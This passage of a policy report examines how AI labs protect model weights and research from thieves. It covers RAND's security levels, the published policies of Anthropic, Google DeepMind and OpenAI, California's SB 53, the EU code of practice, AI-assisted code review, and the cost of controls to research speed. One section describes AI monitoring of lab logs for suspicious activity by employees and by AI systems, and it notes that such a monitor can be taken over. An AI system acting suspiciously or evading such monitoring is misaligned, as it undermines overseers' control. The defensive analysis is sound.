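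At security level 3 (SL3), RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

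RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a later attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres. It takes researchers' productivity into account, and its developers can update it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND extend the scheme to research knowledge. They propose five matching levels based on compartmentalization, so employees see only the information their work requires. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The upper two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

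### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, describes more than 100 security controls for the weights of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which prescribe stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company had introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The announcement does not give the transfer limit or the number of people with access, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic.

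These controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That month Anthropic also changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process weights, so the exclusion covered the employees whose accounts would be most useful to a thief.

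The standard presumably still covered an outsider who took over such an account, since he is not an insider. But after he signs in, the lab's systems may not be able to tell him from the employee. RAND points out that measures against insiders also work against attackers who pose as them. A lab that has no good way to stop a dishonest employee will also struggle to stop an outsider using an employee's account.

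In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. For the whole industry, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers also be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

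Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it promises to delay development if necessary to meet the recommendations.

The rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the policy has no threshold for a model's hacking ability, although hacking influenced much of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, including its appendix on weight security. This gap matters because the attackers described here steal data for a living and would probably want a stolen model mainly to break into more companies.

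The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's definition of SL2 does not cover insiders, so even a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction might have no special protection against a bribed employee.

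OpenAI told Reuters that its security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and states, according to AsiaOne. That list includes every kind of attacker in RAND's scheme, but it describes an aim, not how much effort an attacker would need. OpenAI's statement that its main code repository doesn't hold the weights is more specific and suggests that Ana's access to code would not be enough to copy them.

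### What the law requires

Voluntary policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Both laws leave labs much freedom to choose their own security measures.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't prescribe hardware keys or a RAND level. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovered a theft before anyone had misused the model might therefore have no duty to report it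 under SB 53.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days. The code gives labs considerable room to decide how capable an insider to plan for.

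### What AI review of code can and cannot reach

AI models have become good at finding software flaws, as the tests by Hacktron and Cathedral showed. If labs use them to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them, attackers will have more reason to target people and credentials instead. Attackers deceived someone in nine of the fourteen cases compared earlier, and in none of those nine are they known to have used a software flaw to get in. Fixing every flaw in the code would not have helped Clorox's help desk verify who was calling, or stopped an employee from approving a fake application on the real Salesforce site.

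Code review could still have limited what some attackers did next. For example, it might have found the administrator's password that Uber's attacker said he discovered in a script. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password. Ordinary scanning programs already find many of these, especially keys with a recognisable format. An AI model can also detect a password in an unusual form by analysing what the surrounding code does.

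AI can find faults in the sign-in system. A review of OpenAI's code and settings might have caught the single sign-on fault that Hacktron used. AI could also look for old applications that accept only a password, or employees who have the power to approve new applications but don't need it. But somebody still has to act on the findings, and in 2023 Cloudflare failed to deal with four of its exposed credentials.

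AI can also watch for unusual behaviour after sign-in. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious activity by both employees and AI systems. This could expose an impostor in Ana's account who opened projects unrelated to her work.

False alarms make it difficult to monitor a lab's activity with AI. If a lab records a million actions a day and the AI wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 false alarms to check every day. Monitoring access to the weights is easier if few people have it. If 20 people can copy the weights and they do so a total of ten times a month, a person can check every case. A monitoring system that can read all the lab's code and logs also needs strong protection, because an attacker who takes it over can search everything it has collected.

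### Security and the speed of research

Stricter controls slow researchers down, but the total time lost depends on how many of them need the protected material. Suppose extra approvals take each affected researcher 15 minutes a day. The lab loses 250 hours of work a day if the approvals affect 1,000 researchers, but only 12.5 hours if they affect just the 50 who work directly with the weights.

Some of the lost work would be safety research. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, gives its users full access to the weights. SL3 would rule this out except on an isolated network, which is expensive and hard to provide for many people. Some of the experts said weights could not be secure unless the lab limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

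Competition makes delays more damaging. AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI employees who raised concerns got the impression that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. It adds that slower progress could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

Labs can still do a good deal without slowing research much. Hardware keys and strict account recovery take little of a researcher's time, and few researchers would notice if the lab removed stray copies of the weights and required two people to approve new ones. These measures would block or greatly hinder most of the methods described here if attackers used those methods to go after weights. The argument for SL4 depends more on the threat from states, and the cases here provide little evidence about that because criminals carried out most of the attacks.

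Restricting research documents is a harder choice. Researchers benefit from reading about one another's work, but if the documents are open to all staff, an intruder with one account can read them too, as the hacker in OpenAI's internal forum did in 2023. A lab could begin by restricting only the few methods that would help a competitor most. If every lab had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind its competitors by complying, although all would lose some research time.
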